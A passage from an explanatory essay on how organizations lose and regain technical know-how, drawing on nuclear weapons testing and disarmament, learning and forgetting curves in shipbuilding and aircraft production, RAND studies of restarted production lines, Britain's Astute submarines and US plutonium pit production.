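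The team also had some indirect help from experts. Nautilus reports that when the physicists wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers worked out what the result would have been. The quality of the answers depended on the designers' judgement. A real country would have to run the experiments itself. It could learn the same things, but it would take longer and make more mistakes.

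Frank didn't think just any three physicists could have done it. He told one audience that these three were in the top quarter of new American PhDs. He also rejected the popular idea that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper, and said most technical people would expect knowledge and understanding to be much harder to pass on. Dobson and his colleagues considered their design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

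### Simulation in place of testing

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so one central part of the designers' practice has stopped. The government responded with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which paid for new laboratory facilities and much better simulation so that the laboratories could vouch for old warheads without exploding any. If this works, the third step of the argument fails, because the designers have another way to practise.

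An earlier pause in nuclear testing gives some reason for doubt. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. One of the older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers began to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which put many of them in doubt.

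In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and former staff to discuss the future. They feared, among other things, that plenty of people would be willing to approve untested weapons, especially ones they had designed themselves. Lost judgement may therefore be hard to notice. An organization that has lost it can still produce answers, and may even produce them more confidently because fewer experienced people are there to object. However, designers now believe they understand the ageing problem that surprised their predecessors, and current simulations are far better than those of 1958.

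Benjamin Sims, who works at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke raise another objection in their study of how the laboratories adapted to the end of testing. In Ritchie's summary, they describe stewardship as a repair in which people rebuilt facilities, reorganized the institutions and gave the work a new purpose, so that knowledge about weapons came from modelling instead of explosions. In their view, people have to keep repairing and revising such knowledge even in good times. If so, colleagues remake tacit knowledge as they work together, even around a different kind of work, rather than simply inheriting it intact or losing it.

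This describes what the laboratories did well, and it weakens the prediction that ending testing would by itself lead to an accidental uninvention. It applies less to a country that closes its laboratories, since the repair took thousands of employed specialists and a massive investment. The laboratories' knowledge also changed, as they became better at looking after existing weapons and worse at testing.

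The loss of nuclear testing skill is the clearest case of forgetting in this debate, because the US government tried to prevent it. From 1993, official policy required the country to be able to carry out a test within two to three years of deciding to do so. Staff at the Nevada test site ran exercises and kept a list of retired staff they could call on. Even so, a 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which Ritchie cites, found that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer used. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that testing would "in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

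Official estimates are more optimistic than Hopkins's. In 2017 the Department of Energy said that a simple nuclear test would take six to ten months if the government waived some of the usual procedures, a fully instrumented test two to three years, and a test for a new capability five years. Nobody has tried out these plans, and Hopkins may be nearer the truth. But even if testing had to be "reinvented", a country that still has its weapons laboratories would need only some years to do it.

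### The advantages of coming second

Even if the lost skill were as hard to acquire the second time, someone reinventing the bomb would have several other advantages over the people who built the first one.

Dobson told an interviewer that his team's big advantage over the wartime physicists was that "we knew it could work." Governments benefit from that knowledge even more than designers do, because it settles whether the money is worth spending. The Soviet Union had only a modest research effort until the American bombs of 1945, and then gave the project top priority. In France, many people thought that only a superpower could build a bomb until Britain tested one in 1952. Doubts that a hydrogen bomb was feasible also held up the American programme, and three of the four countries that followed went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had.

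Earlier programmes also showed which approaches worked, so a newcomer could concentrate on one of them. Some of the skill also survives outside weapons work. MacKenzie and Spinardi point to civil nuclear power and to other military and industrial trades. Dennis gives the example of the United States in the 1930s, where nearly every technically minded young man built radios as a hobby, so physicists came to the wartime project already able to solder, trace faults and read a circuit diagram. A country that gave up its weapons but kept its reactors and its electronics industry would therefore start well ahead of where Los Alamos started, though it would still lack people who could tell a sound design from one that only looked right.

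### When forgetting is the goal

In the 1990s the American nuclear weapons complex was losing designers and closing plants, and most officials saw this as a problem. Critics in Washington accused the Clinton administration of "erosion by design", and Congress set up a commission on how to recruit and keep experts. Ritchie considers the same events from the viewpoint of someone who wants disarmament to last. For that person, each unfilled post helps by making a return to nuclear weapons a little harder.

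Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on abandoned technologies. In weak decline, a country has stopped making or using something but still has the people, equipment and organizations to start again fairly easily. In strong decline, these have also gone or fallen apart. He quotes MacKenzie's illustration of a world with no car factories, petrol or roads, where nobody alive has ever driven and people are content with other transport. That world has in a sense uninvented the car, even though its libraries may still have books on motor mechanics.

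The one large attempt to manage know-how in a weapons complex that was breaking up came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States helped fund science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian projects. The immediate aim was to stop them from selling their skills abroad. Destroying missiles does not remove what their designers know, so the practical course is to give the designers other work and let their old skills fade.

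Ritchie describes several limits to disarmament by forgetting. A country with civil or naval reactors could rebuild nuclear weapons more easily than one without, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members the right to peaceful nuclear energy. A simple bomb for an aircraft would be much easier to recover than a small warhead for a missile. He also accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility, since a state determined to rebuild no matter what it took would probably succeed.

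Some supporters of disarmament suggest that states without nuclear weapons could still deter each other, because each could make new ones in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a warning from a writer named Ford that it can be "terribly hard to re-learn" such work after a long absence. The hope that the technology will be forgotten therefore conflicts with the hope of deterrence through rebuilding, because the more thoroughly a country forgets, the less it can rely on rebuilding in time. Ritchie is also sceptical that a disarmed state could keep its weapons complex ready for long, and the trouble with test readiness supports his view.

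The evidence suggests that a country returning to nuclear weapons after a long break would face delay, extra cost and less confidence in what it built, but not that it would be permanently unable to build them. The Nth Country Experiment and the record of countries that built a bomb with little or no help are both strong evidence against permanent loss. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process without stopping it. They thought that, in a world with open borders and good intelligence services, the delay might be long enough for others to discover a rebuilding effort before it succeeded. Nobody can yet say how long the delay would be, because no country with an established arsenal has given it up and then tried to get it back.

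## How fast an organization's production skill fades

Nobody can measure how fast weapons designers lose their judgement. Production skill is easier to measure because factories that build the same thing many times record the labour hours for each unit. If the hours fall as workers gain experience and rise again after a slow period, the rise roughly measures how much skill the organization has lost. Economists have applied this method mainly to American cargo ships of the Second World War and an airliner of the 1970s. Their estimates differ so widely that a yard that stopped for a year could lose only a little of the skill it had gained, or almost all of it.

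### The learning curve

The learning curve is the regular fall in labour or cost per unit as an organization makes more units. T. P. Wright described it for aircraft in 1936, and economists still use his formula:

hours per unit = A · E^−b

E stands for experience, which in the simplest version is the number of units made so far. A is the number of hours the first unit took, and b sets how steeply the hours fall. Engineers usually express the steepness as the percentage fall each time E doubles. Wright's work made a 20 percent fall the standard assumption. Doubling E multiplies the hours by 2^−b, so a 20 percent fall means that 2^−b = 0.8, which gives b ≈ 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. The next 20 percent fall requires eight more aircraft, and the one after that requires another sixteen.

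The name "learning curve" implies that learning causes the fall in unit cost. The economist Peter Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his own results a learning curve and proposed three explanations for them. A factory's machines and supply of parts, among other things, can also improve as its total output grows.

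What people learn from production depends on the industry. In *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, Benkard contrasts aircraft and ship production with chemical and semiconductor production. Aircraft and ship workers mostly get faster by repeating their tasks, while engineers in a chemical plant improve the process through many small changes. A halt in production would probably affect the two differently, because a temperature setting is easier to record than a riveter's skill.

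### Adding forgetting to the formula

In Wright's formula experience never fades, so a ship finished ten years ago counts as much as one finished last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed this in a 1990 study of wartime shipyards. They replaced E with a stock of experience, K, that loses a fixed share of its value every month:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

- K(t) is the stock of experience at the end of month t, counted in units of the product.
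- K(t−1) is the stock one month earlier.
- q(t) is the number of units finished during month t.
- λ is the retention rate, the share of the old stock that survives the month.

Hours per unit are then A · K^−b. If λ is 1, no experience fades and K is total output, as in the ordinary learning curve. If λ is 0.9, the organization loses a tenth of its accumulated experience each month and has to keep producing to replace it.

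If a yard finishes ten ships a month, its stock of experience stops growing when the monthly loss equals the ten ships it adds, at K = q/(1 − λ). That is 250 ships if λ is 0.96, but only 40 if λ is 0.75. Once the stock stops growing, the hours per ship stay level, however long the yard keeps building at that rate. If orders fall to five ships a month, the stock shrinks and the hours per ship rise, even though the yard never closes.

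Forgetting is therefore hard to detect when production is steady. Benkard notes that the records of a smooth programme might fit a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting just as well as a 25 percent learning rate with 5 percent forgetting. To tell these apart, researchers need a product whose output rose and fell considerably while its design stayed much the same.

### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship, a standard wartime cargo vessel, looked like a good case for studying production skill. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) reports that 16 American yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years, by far the largest production run of any single ship design. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour, and the record ship, delivered in June 1943, took 406,000. The economist Robert Lucas called the Liberty figures "the best evidence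 I know of" on how productivity changes on the job.

Argote, Beckman and Epple analyzed data from 13 of the yards and found, in effect, that recent output explained a yard's productivity much better than total output did. They estimated that a yard retained about 75 percent of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped for a year would keep only 0.75^12, or 3.2 percent, of its experience.

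The yards' own figures contain a hint of something similar. At each of the four largest yards, the last Liberty ship took more labour than the yard's record low, by 13 to 17 percent at three yards and by 80 percent at the Oregon yard. On an ordinary learning curve, labour per ship never rises. But by definition no ship could have taken less labour than the record low, and Calship, for one, had by then taken on other work, including 30 tankers and preparations for a larger cargo ship.

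### An airliner whose hours went back up

Benkard found a much clearer upturn in the L-1011, of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. The company gave him complete direct labour hours for all but the last twelve aircraft. Demand for airliners was erratic, and Lockheed's output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. Labour hours per aircraft fell in the usual way until number 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose to a second peak at number 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

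Benkard first tried the ordinary learning curve. It fitted the first 112 aircraft well, with hours per aircraft falling 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled, but it fitted the full production run poorly. He then looked for other causes of the later rise in hours. The machinists were on strike for the last three months of 1977, but Lockheed was building few aircraft then, and he found no sign of a lasting effect. Lockheed might also have kept idle workers on its payroll during the slump, but then hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest. Instead, the second peak came when output was high again.

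When Benkard let experience fade in the formula, it fit much better, matching both the fall in hours and the later rise. His first estimate of λ was 0.952 a month. But some of the extra hours came from learning to build the L-1011-500, a shorter version of the aircraft that Lockheed introduced in 1978. When Benkard allowed for this, his estimate rose to 0.960, which means that 61 percent of the stock of experience survives a year.

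Benkard estimated that experience with one version of the Lockheed L-1011 was worth only about 70 percent as much for building the other, though Lockheed made both on the same line. The first L-1011-500 needed roughly 25 percent more labour than another aircraft of the older type would have. So an organization that restarts with a modified product has more to learn than what it forgot during the gap.

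Benkard also calculated how many hours other production schedules would have required. If Lockheed had built a single version at 20 aircraft a year, each would have taken 374,000 hours on average. At 40 a year, the average would have been 325,000, or 13 percent less, because more of the experience would have been recent. Under an ordinary learning curve, which assumes no forgetting, the average would have been the same at both rates.

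### The dispute over the rates

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) re-examines Liberty ship production using figures he compiled from original records in the US National Archives. He reports rates of forgetting "much smaller than previously reported", which "may well be zero". With these records, he could account for differences in what the yards were building. A yard that switches from cargo ships to tankers will need more hours for a while, and without a record of the switch, the extra hours look like forgetting.

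*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, quotes a summary in which Hidalgo puts the 1990 estimate at 15 to 25 percent a month and Thompson's at 3 to 6 percent. Hidalgo concludes that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. This is true only at the upper end of Thompson's range. At 3 percent a month, it would take almost two years. In his own summary, Thompson also leaves open a rate of zero, so his 3 to 6 percent range is best read as covering only the estimates in which he found forgetting.

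Thompson had already questioned how much the yards learned in the 1997 draft. Earlier researchers, including Argote and her colleagues, had measured a yard's equipment by counting its building berths, a number that hardly changed. Thompson found that the money approved for Calship's original berths was only a third of the total approved for the yard. Later sums paid for more welding equipment, a bigger prefabrication area and cranes that could lift larger sections of hull. Because this investment grew along with total output, researchers had credited experience with much of the improvement that came from the investment.

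One objection is that managers may have learned from experience which equipment to buy. Thompson replied that every major investment followed an unexpected increase in orders, such as the one after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But his footnotes contain some evidence for the objection. The vice-chairman of the commission that ran the programme told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted".

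Thompson also found that the ships got worse. Yards paid bonuses for fast work and supervised it poorly, and more than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous. The more productive a yard was when it built a ship, the more likely the ship was to crack. The earliest ships were also slow to build because the yards were still unfinished. Thompson thought that completing the yards might alone explain half the growth in productivity during the war. The draft concluded that learning explained almost none of the growth, though the article he published in 2001 made a weaker claim.

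If he is even partly right, a yard that keeps its equipment during a stop would also keep the productivity that came from it. Overlooking investment could also have distorted the estimates of forgetting. Hours per ship level off both when a yard stops adding equipment and when forgetting cancels out new experience, so a researcher without data on the investment may mistake the first for the second.

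*Organizational and individual learning and forgetting* (Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, 2012) similarly challenges the L-1011 figures. Two of the three researchers had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival. Clement (2011) describes their two tests in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. They first examined costs around strikes on the L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas MD-80 production lines. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then soon returned to normal.

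They then built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages, and airliners grounded for maintenance. Groundings mattered because airlines sometimes demanded parts from unfinished aircraft. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without including organizational forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, the estimated forgetting shrank but did not disappear.

The evidence from strikes is limited because the same workers came back afterwards and supervisors had kept the line going in the meantime. It shows that a short stop does little harm to an organization that keeps its people, but Benkard was explaining several years of layoffs and rehiring. The argument about parts shortages is stronger. Benkard had tested for the strike and for the cost of speeding up production, and neither changed his results, but he had very little information about materials. Kleiner and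 his colleagues had no records of Lockheed's parts shortages either, and used a substitute measure. A company that expands quickly after a slump is likely to be short of both parts and experienced workers, so researchers may never be able to fully separate the two effects from the figures.

Estimates of the rate of forgetting have mostly fallen as researchers have accounted for new product versions, equipment or missing parts. A retention rate of 0.75 a month now looks much too low, even for the shipyards it came from. Benkard's 0.96 is more credible, but it may still be somewhat low.

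### What a one-year stop would cost

The formulas convert a retention rate into labour hours. If a plant makes nothing for 12 months, its stock of experience falls to λ^12 of its earlier level, and the hours for the next unit are multiplied by λ^(−12b). The table applies the standard learning rate of 20 percent, or b = 0.32, to the different estimates. It is only illustrative because it combines figures from different studies.

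| Monthly retention rate | Source of the rate | Experience left after 12 months | Hours for the next unit, compared with before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 3% | 3.0 times |
| 0.94 | Upper end of the forgetting range given for Thompson | 48% | 1.27 times |
| 0.96 | Benkard | 61% | 1.17 times |
| 0.97 | Lower end of the same range | 69% | 1.12 times |
| 1.00 | No forgetting, which Thompson could not rule out | 100% | No change |

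The yard would need three times the labour for its next ship if its retention rate were 0.75, but about 17 percent more if the rate were 0.96. A customer might barely notice the smaller increase among the other costs of restarting.

The effect of a stop also depends on the learning rate, which researchers estimate together with the retention rate. Once Benkard allowed for forgetting, he needed a steeper learning curve (b = 0.63) to explain how fast the hours had fallen at the beginning. With his estimates of both rates, a one-year stop would raise the hours by 36 percent, twice as much as in the table.

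The choice between these rates matters most for gaps of a few months to a few years, such as those caused by a slump in orders, and less for longer ones. After fifteen years, roughly the shortest estimate of the gap in Fogbank production, a monthly retention rate of 0.96 leaves less than a tenth of one percent of the original experience, and 0.97 leaves less than half of one percent. Only a rate very close to 1 would preserve much, and such a rate is hard to believe once most of the workforce has retired.

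### Why organizations forget

An organization can lose experience without anyone forgetting anything, when experienced workers leave and new ones take over their jobs. Benkard thought this was probably important at Lockheed, which laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire them when orders recovered.

The machinists' contract made things worse by giving senior workers first claim on better jobs when these opened up and letting them take junior workers' jobs in a layoff. Each move left another job to fill, so one vacancy could put as many as ten people into new positions. All of them might be skilled and still have to learn their new jobs. Lockheed could therefore lose experience on a task even though the person who used to do it still worked there.

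Individuals forget as well. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory experiment by Charles Bailey, found that people forget step-by-step procedures much more easily than continuous skills such as cycling. Aircraft workers get little chance to refresh their skills, since a single assembly can take four weeks and they may seldom repeat the same task.

When a team like the F-1's builders breaks up, it also loses its coordination. Benkard cites the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who argued that organizations remember a routine mainly by carrying it out. Executives told him that they avoided changing a production process once it was running, because even an improvement could disrupt the workers' routines and reduce productivity.

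Researchers can seldom tell how much knowledge a company loses because workers forget and how much because they leave, since most researchers have only company-wide figures. David and Brachet (2011) explain in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* that the usual equation applies one retention rate to all of a company's past output, whoever did the work. In an invented example, each month people who stay lose 2 percent of their experience, while the company loses 6 percent of what departed workers had taught it. A researcher with only output figures would get a single rate between the two. A company with no departures but more forgetful staff could have the same rate.

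David and Brachet used records of ambulance calls to injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005 to track the performance of individual paramedics. They found that paramedics lost skill, but that staff turnover reduced their companies' experience twice as much as this skill loss did.

The ratio may not carry over to a shipyard, because ambulance companies have trouble keeping paramedics and a paramedic's work depends less on a large team. In the Liberty yards, Argote and her colleagues found no significant effect from hiring and departures. *Organizational Memory Loss*, a blog post, cites 2025 research on office work that agrees with the ambulance study. In computer projects at 94 US government agencies, turnover significantly disrupted the results.

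For a restart, the cause of the skill loss matters more than its overall rate. If most of the loss comes from turnover, a company that can recall its old crew after a year has lost fairly little. If it comes from individual forgetting, the same crew will return out of practice. If it comes from lost coordination, rehiring everyone might not help much until they have worked together again for a while.

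### From a slow line to a closed one

None of these rates comes from a plant that had been closed for years. Lockheed finished four L-1011s even in its worst year, and the Liberty yards were working through a wartime boom. Applying these rates to a closed plant assumes that experience fades the same way whether or not anyone is still doing the work.

Production skill may fade faster after a plant closes than on a slow line. On a slow line, some experienced people remain for newcomers to watch, and colleagues can often cover for the know-how lost with each departure. When a plant closes, everyone leaves within a short time and nobody is left to teach. The skill is then lost in a few large steps, which the smooth monthly decline in the equation does not capture.

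Skill may also fade more slowly after a line closes. Some of the forgetting on a running line comes from constant hiring, layoffs and job changes, which end when the line does. Drawings and machines may survive in good order. If most of the old workers are still nearby and willing to return, the company might recover much of its skill quickly. Benkard mentions that Lockheed moved production of another aircraft, the P-3 patrol plane, twice. The move in the middle of a production run had what he calls a disastrous effect, while the move between two runs had hardly any. He gives no details, but the case suggests that a gap does not always make a disruption worse.

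The equation gives implausible results over a long gap because it sets no lower limit on the stock of experience. In the earlier example, a yard finishes ten ships a month, with a retention rate of 0.75 and a stock of experience worth 40 ships. After 13 idle months the stock would be worth less than one ship, and the next ship would take more labour than the yard's first. With a retention rate of 0.96, the yard would reach the same point after just over eleven years. But a yard that still has its drawings and cranes, and knows that its designs work, should not do worse than a yard with nothing. Professional cost estimators use other rules for production gaps, which do set a lower limit.

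Labour hours also measure only how much work a product takes, not its quality. They didn't reveal the defects in the Liberty ships that cracked, and no retention rate would have predicted the bad batches of Fogbank.

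## What restarts have cost, and when they were hard

The best figures on restarting closed production lines come from the American aircraft industry. As the Cold War ended, the Pentagon expected to shut many weapons lines and asked the research organization RAND how hard it would be to reopen them. Birkler, Large and colleagues gathered records on eleven programmes for *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (1993). Manufacturers had restarted seven of them, including the C-5 transport, the U-2 spy plane and the Maverick missile, and had proposed or seriously considered restarting the other four. In almost every comparison, the second start took much less work than the first.

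### Half the labour of the first start

The clearest figures compare the labour needed for the first unit off the reopened line with that needed for the very first unit years earlier.

| Type of labour | Restart's first unit as a share of the original first unit (average) | Range | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 52% | 29–82% | 10 |
| Quality assurance | 52% | 35–74% | 4 |
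| Tooling | 40% | 18–55% | 3 |
| Engineering | 29% | 6–53% | 3 |

The report's summary gives 20 percent for engineering, which doesn't match the average of its three observations. With so few cases and such a wide range, neither figure is precise.

A restart also needs one-time labour, such as setting up the tools and the flow of work before the line makes anything. Birkler and colleagues put this at about 10 percent of the original amount, but they had usable figures for only two programmes. The figure for the C-5 was 11 percent. The figures for the S-3, a Navy aircraft for hunting submarines, came from a proposal to restart the line. Lockheed made both aircraft and almost certainly drew on the C-5 when it wrote the S-3 proposal, so the 10 percent estimate rests largely on one real restart.

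The first aircraft arrived about three years after the contract, one or two years sooner than in the original programmes. The practical advantage was larger than the time saved, because the armed forces already had trained mechanics, manuals and spare parts for the type.

The companies said the second start was easier because the drawings and tools had already been corrected. In the original programmes, drawings had come late or incomplete, which led to mistakes in the tools and to parts that were hard to make or fit together. Much of what a company learns from its first aircraft is made explicit in this way and can be kept after the line closes.

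Birkler and colleagues also compared whole learning curves. In all 37 comparisons, the restart began with less labour than the original programme and then improved more slowly. Each time output doubled, production labour fell by an average of 20 percent in the original programmes and 12 percent after the restart. Ten further cases had only one data point after the restart, which lay below the original curve in nine cases and on it in one.

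The 37 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from a handful of programmes. Most programmes appear several times because the records separate engineering, tooling, production and quality assurance. The count also excludes the B-1 bomber, which was stopped before it reached full production. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because it holds in every comparison.

Restarting took about half the labour of building the first unit, but much more than continuing production would have. On a standard 20 percent learning curve, the hundredth aircraft takes about 23 percent of the hours of the first. If the line then stops and restarts at 52 percent of the first aircraft's hours, the next aircraft takes more than twice as many hours as the one before it. In 16 of the 20 comparisons that excluded one-time labour, the restart began no further along the original curve than the tenth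 unit.

### Rules for pricing a gap

Companies and government buyers have estimated the cost of production gaps for decades, mostly with simple rules. One of the earliest, from the US Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division in 1957, depends only on the length of the gap. Under this rule, a manufacturer loses 40 percent of its learning after six months and all of it after 48 months, so that the next unit costs as much as the first one did.

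The rule measures learning in units, which makes the early loss sound worse than it is. If a company has built 100 aircraft and stops for six months, the next one takes as much labour as the 60th. On a 20 percent learning curve, that is only about 18 percent more than the 100th took. After a 48-month stop, the next aircraft would take more than four times as much labour as the 100th.

The aircraft records contradict the rule's prediction of total loss. The C-5 line was idle for about twelve years, three times as long as total loss should take under the rule, yet it restarted at well below its original cost. Birkler and colleagues concluded that their data did not support any rule based on the length of the gap alone. In their statistical analysis, the length had no detectable effect on labour per unit, but it did have an effect when they included one-time work.

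Industry opinion was similar. At a workshop in 1992, contractors agreed that a company loses almost everything it is going to lose in the first year or two. Government auditors who examined a shipbuilder in the 1970s thought that most of the loss came within 14 months, and that most of the learning would never disappear because it was recorded in documents. In Lockheed's experience, the loss was not total even after ten years, provided the approach to tooling had not changed.

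If this is right, the loss on a closed line rises steeply at first and then levels off, whereas the economists' equation has a constant monthly rate of loss. But the evidence is weak, because a dozen or so programmes are too few to rule out an effect of time, and contractors who hoped to sell restarts had a reason to understate it.

Other estimators based their figures on what had survived rather than on the length of the break. George Anderlohr's method, designed for contract negotiations, divides learning into five parts: the workers' skill, the supervisors' skill, the continuity of production, the special tools and the written methods. In his example, each part counts for a fifth of the total. After a six-month break, three-quarters of the workers and supervisors are still available, and they have forgotten a third of what they knew, so half of the learning in each of those two parts remains.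 The workstations are gone, so continuity is lost completely. Sixty percent of the tools and 90 percent of the written methods remain. In total, half of the learning is lost.

Suppose the first unit took 1,000 hours and the 50th took 400. One method estimates that a six-month break would erase half of the 600 hours saved, so the next unit would take 700. The 1957 rule, applied to the same break and learning curve, gives about 450. Both methods are respectable, but the first estimate is more than 50% higher.

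The US Army used an even cruder method. A 13-month break in production of its AH-1G attack helicopter had raised the average cost by 23.9 percent, so the Army assumed the same percentage increase when it estimated the cost of a later break of at least two years.

In a more detailed computer model from the Aerospace Corporation, production workers accounted for half of the total weight and tools for only 8 percent. Its developers tested it on Minuteman missile components whose production had stopped for 3 to 28 months, and in one set of data its estimates were off by about 8 percent on average. Birkler and colleagues considered it the most usable of the detailed models. Under all of these rules, a restarted unit can cost no more than the original first unit.

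### What the aircraft makers still had

Every aircraft in the RAND sample was still in service. Mechanics maintained it, suppliers made at least some of its parts, and in several cases the original manufacturer overhauled it. The figures on one-time labour come from the C-5 and S-3, and Lockheed kept making spare parts for both after their production lines closed. Although no new aircraft were being built, much of the know-how was still in daily use.

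Birkler and colleagues acknowledged that their sample covered only a few types of system, that few programmes had ever restarted, and that hardly anyone had prepared for a restart when closing the line. They had only anecdotal evidence that a restart was possible without the original developer and manufacturer. All their cases came from a period when a company could hire enough workers who were trained or easy to train. If a whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers dispersed, a restart might be much less practical, although starting a new programme might then be even harder.

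The figures also covered only labour, so they would hardly reflect the kind of supplier loss that troubled Polaroid. Materials made up a little under 20 percent of the cost of a typical fighter airframe, excluding engines and electronics.

RAND found more trouble at ammunition plants, even though they close and reopen lines routinely. Managers described many problems. It was often difficult to find people who knew how to run a particular line, and nobody could be found for a 16-inch shell last produced in the 1950s. Machines broke down after standing idle, even when they had been maintained. Safety rules had changed, sometimes so much that the whole line had to move. Some changes to the original process had been made under waivers, so the official specification did not include them. These lines did reopen, but their problems were similar to Fogbank's on a smaller scale.

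RAND worried most about ships. A navy that has a ship's design can usually reorder the ship from another yard, so the limit is the number of yards with trained staff. For specialized items such as submarine reactor parts, RAND estimated that assembling and qualifying a new staff after a complete stop could take several years. With normal construction time added, the first ship might be ten years away.

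### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain came close to that situation within a few years. It ordered the last of its four Vanguard missile submarines in 1992 and the first three Astute attack submarines in 1997. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness was still finishing the last Vanguard when it won the new contract, so its building trades had a fairly short gap between projects. Its designers had a longer gap because they had done most of their Vanguard work in the 1980s.

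A later RAND study for Britain's Ministry of Defence, *Learning from Experience* (2011), found that submarine design and building skills had atrophied during the gap, which made the Astute programme longer and more expensive. By 2009 the first three boats were 57 months late and £1.35 billion (53 percent) over budget. By then the Ministry and the yard's owner, BAE Systems, had brought in help from Electric Boat, an American builder that had kept designing submarines. The makers of Fogbank could not borrow the missing experience in this way.

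The gap was one of several causes. After the Cold War the Ministry had cut its professional staff and handed the shipbuilder responsibilities the government used to carry, and RAND judged that industry was not ready for them. The Ministry had also expected three-dimensional design software to save a great deal of labour, but it did not. The Astute was also a new design, so there were no corrected drawings to start from. No one has divided the £1.35 billion among these causes, and doing so would be hard because an experienced design team might have caught the mistakes about the software and the contract.

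The study criticized the Ministry for failing to foresee the gap's effects and for leaving the time and money to rebuild the industry out of its estimates. It did not argue that Britain should have avoided the gap. The Astute planners budgeted as though the skills were still there, whereas NNSA at least set aside two years to relearn how to make Fogbank.

### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear warhead. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most American pits, hundreds a year at its height, until 1989. Production then stopped over environmental and regulatory concerns, following a raid by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. Nobody had planned the closure or prepared for a restart. In December 1996 the Department of Energy assigned Los Alamos to restart pit production, beginning with the W88 warhead's pit, which Rocky Flats had been making when it closed.

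Los Alamos had some experience, having made small numbers of pits for research since 1945. The Rocky Flats records had also survived, although according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, workers had boxed them up and sent them to a vault, where they were "nearly forgotten". Bynum, a senior manager of weapons manufacturing at the laboratory, said his staff brought people out of retirement to learn how they had done the work, and reverse-engineered equipment that nobody made any more. They also found that an apparent fault at the old plant had helped it get the right result, so better equipment would have removed something useful, as with Fogbank's impurity.

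The schedule slipped before the work was far along. GAO found that the original goal was ten plutonium pits a year by 2001 and up to fifty by 2005. By 1998 the goal was twenty a year by 2007, and in 2002 NNSA settled on ten. Los Alamos made eleven in 2007, eight of which met the standard for the stockpile. That was 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped making pits and almost 11 years after Los Alamos got the assignment. NNSA put spending from 2001 to 2007 at about $1.29 billion, excluding nearly $300 million of directly related work and a share of over $1 billion in general costs such as security and maintenance.

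Los Alamos could therefore make good pits by 2007, but only in small numbers. GAO blamed the buildings. The chemistry laboratory was half a century old and stood partly over a seismic fault, the vault was short of space, and the main plutonium building had no room for an efficient production line. Congress meanwhile refused to fund a series of larger plants and a new warhead that would have needed them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the W88 run ended in 2011. The next new pit entered the stockpile in October 2024, after a second gap of thirteen years. It was for a different warhead, the W87-1, and the Department of Energy's *NNSA completes and diamond-stamps first plutonium pit for W87-1 warhead* describes eight years of work to develop the processes for qualifying and accepting it.

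The law now requires the capacity to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030, but officials admitted in 2022 that they would miss that target. GAO identified $18 billion to $24 billion in likely costs, and as of April 2026 NNSA still had no full estimate that met GAO's standards. Most of the planned capacity depends on a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) gives the plant's expected completion date as September 2035. In October 2026 NNSA set the budget for the main building at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

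The number of pits Los Alamos makes today is secret. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the law required at least 10 in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, and that NNSA would not say whether it had met the requirement. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said it had "exceeded all" its objectives (Defense Daily, *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*). In April 2026 the energy secretary told Congress that production there had "just begun" (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*).

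Most of the $23.5 billion is the cost of a building, so the sum is a poor measure of what it cost to lose the know-how at Rocky Flats. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*, reports that a government review found that the Savannah River contractor had "underperformed". Other nuclear weapons projects have also gone over budget. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) puts the combined overrun on NNSA's major projects at $4.8 billion, and links many of the overruns to poor management by contractors, weak suppliers and higher prices. About 80 percent of that sum comes from two uranium processing buildings at Y-12, and lost production skill can hardly explain their overruns because the work had continued there in older buildings.

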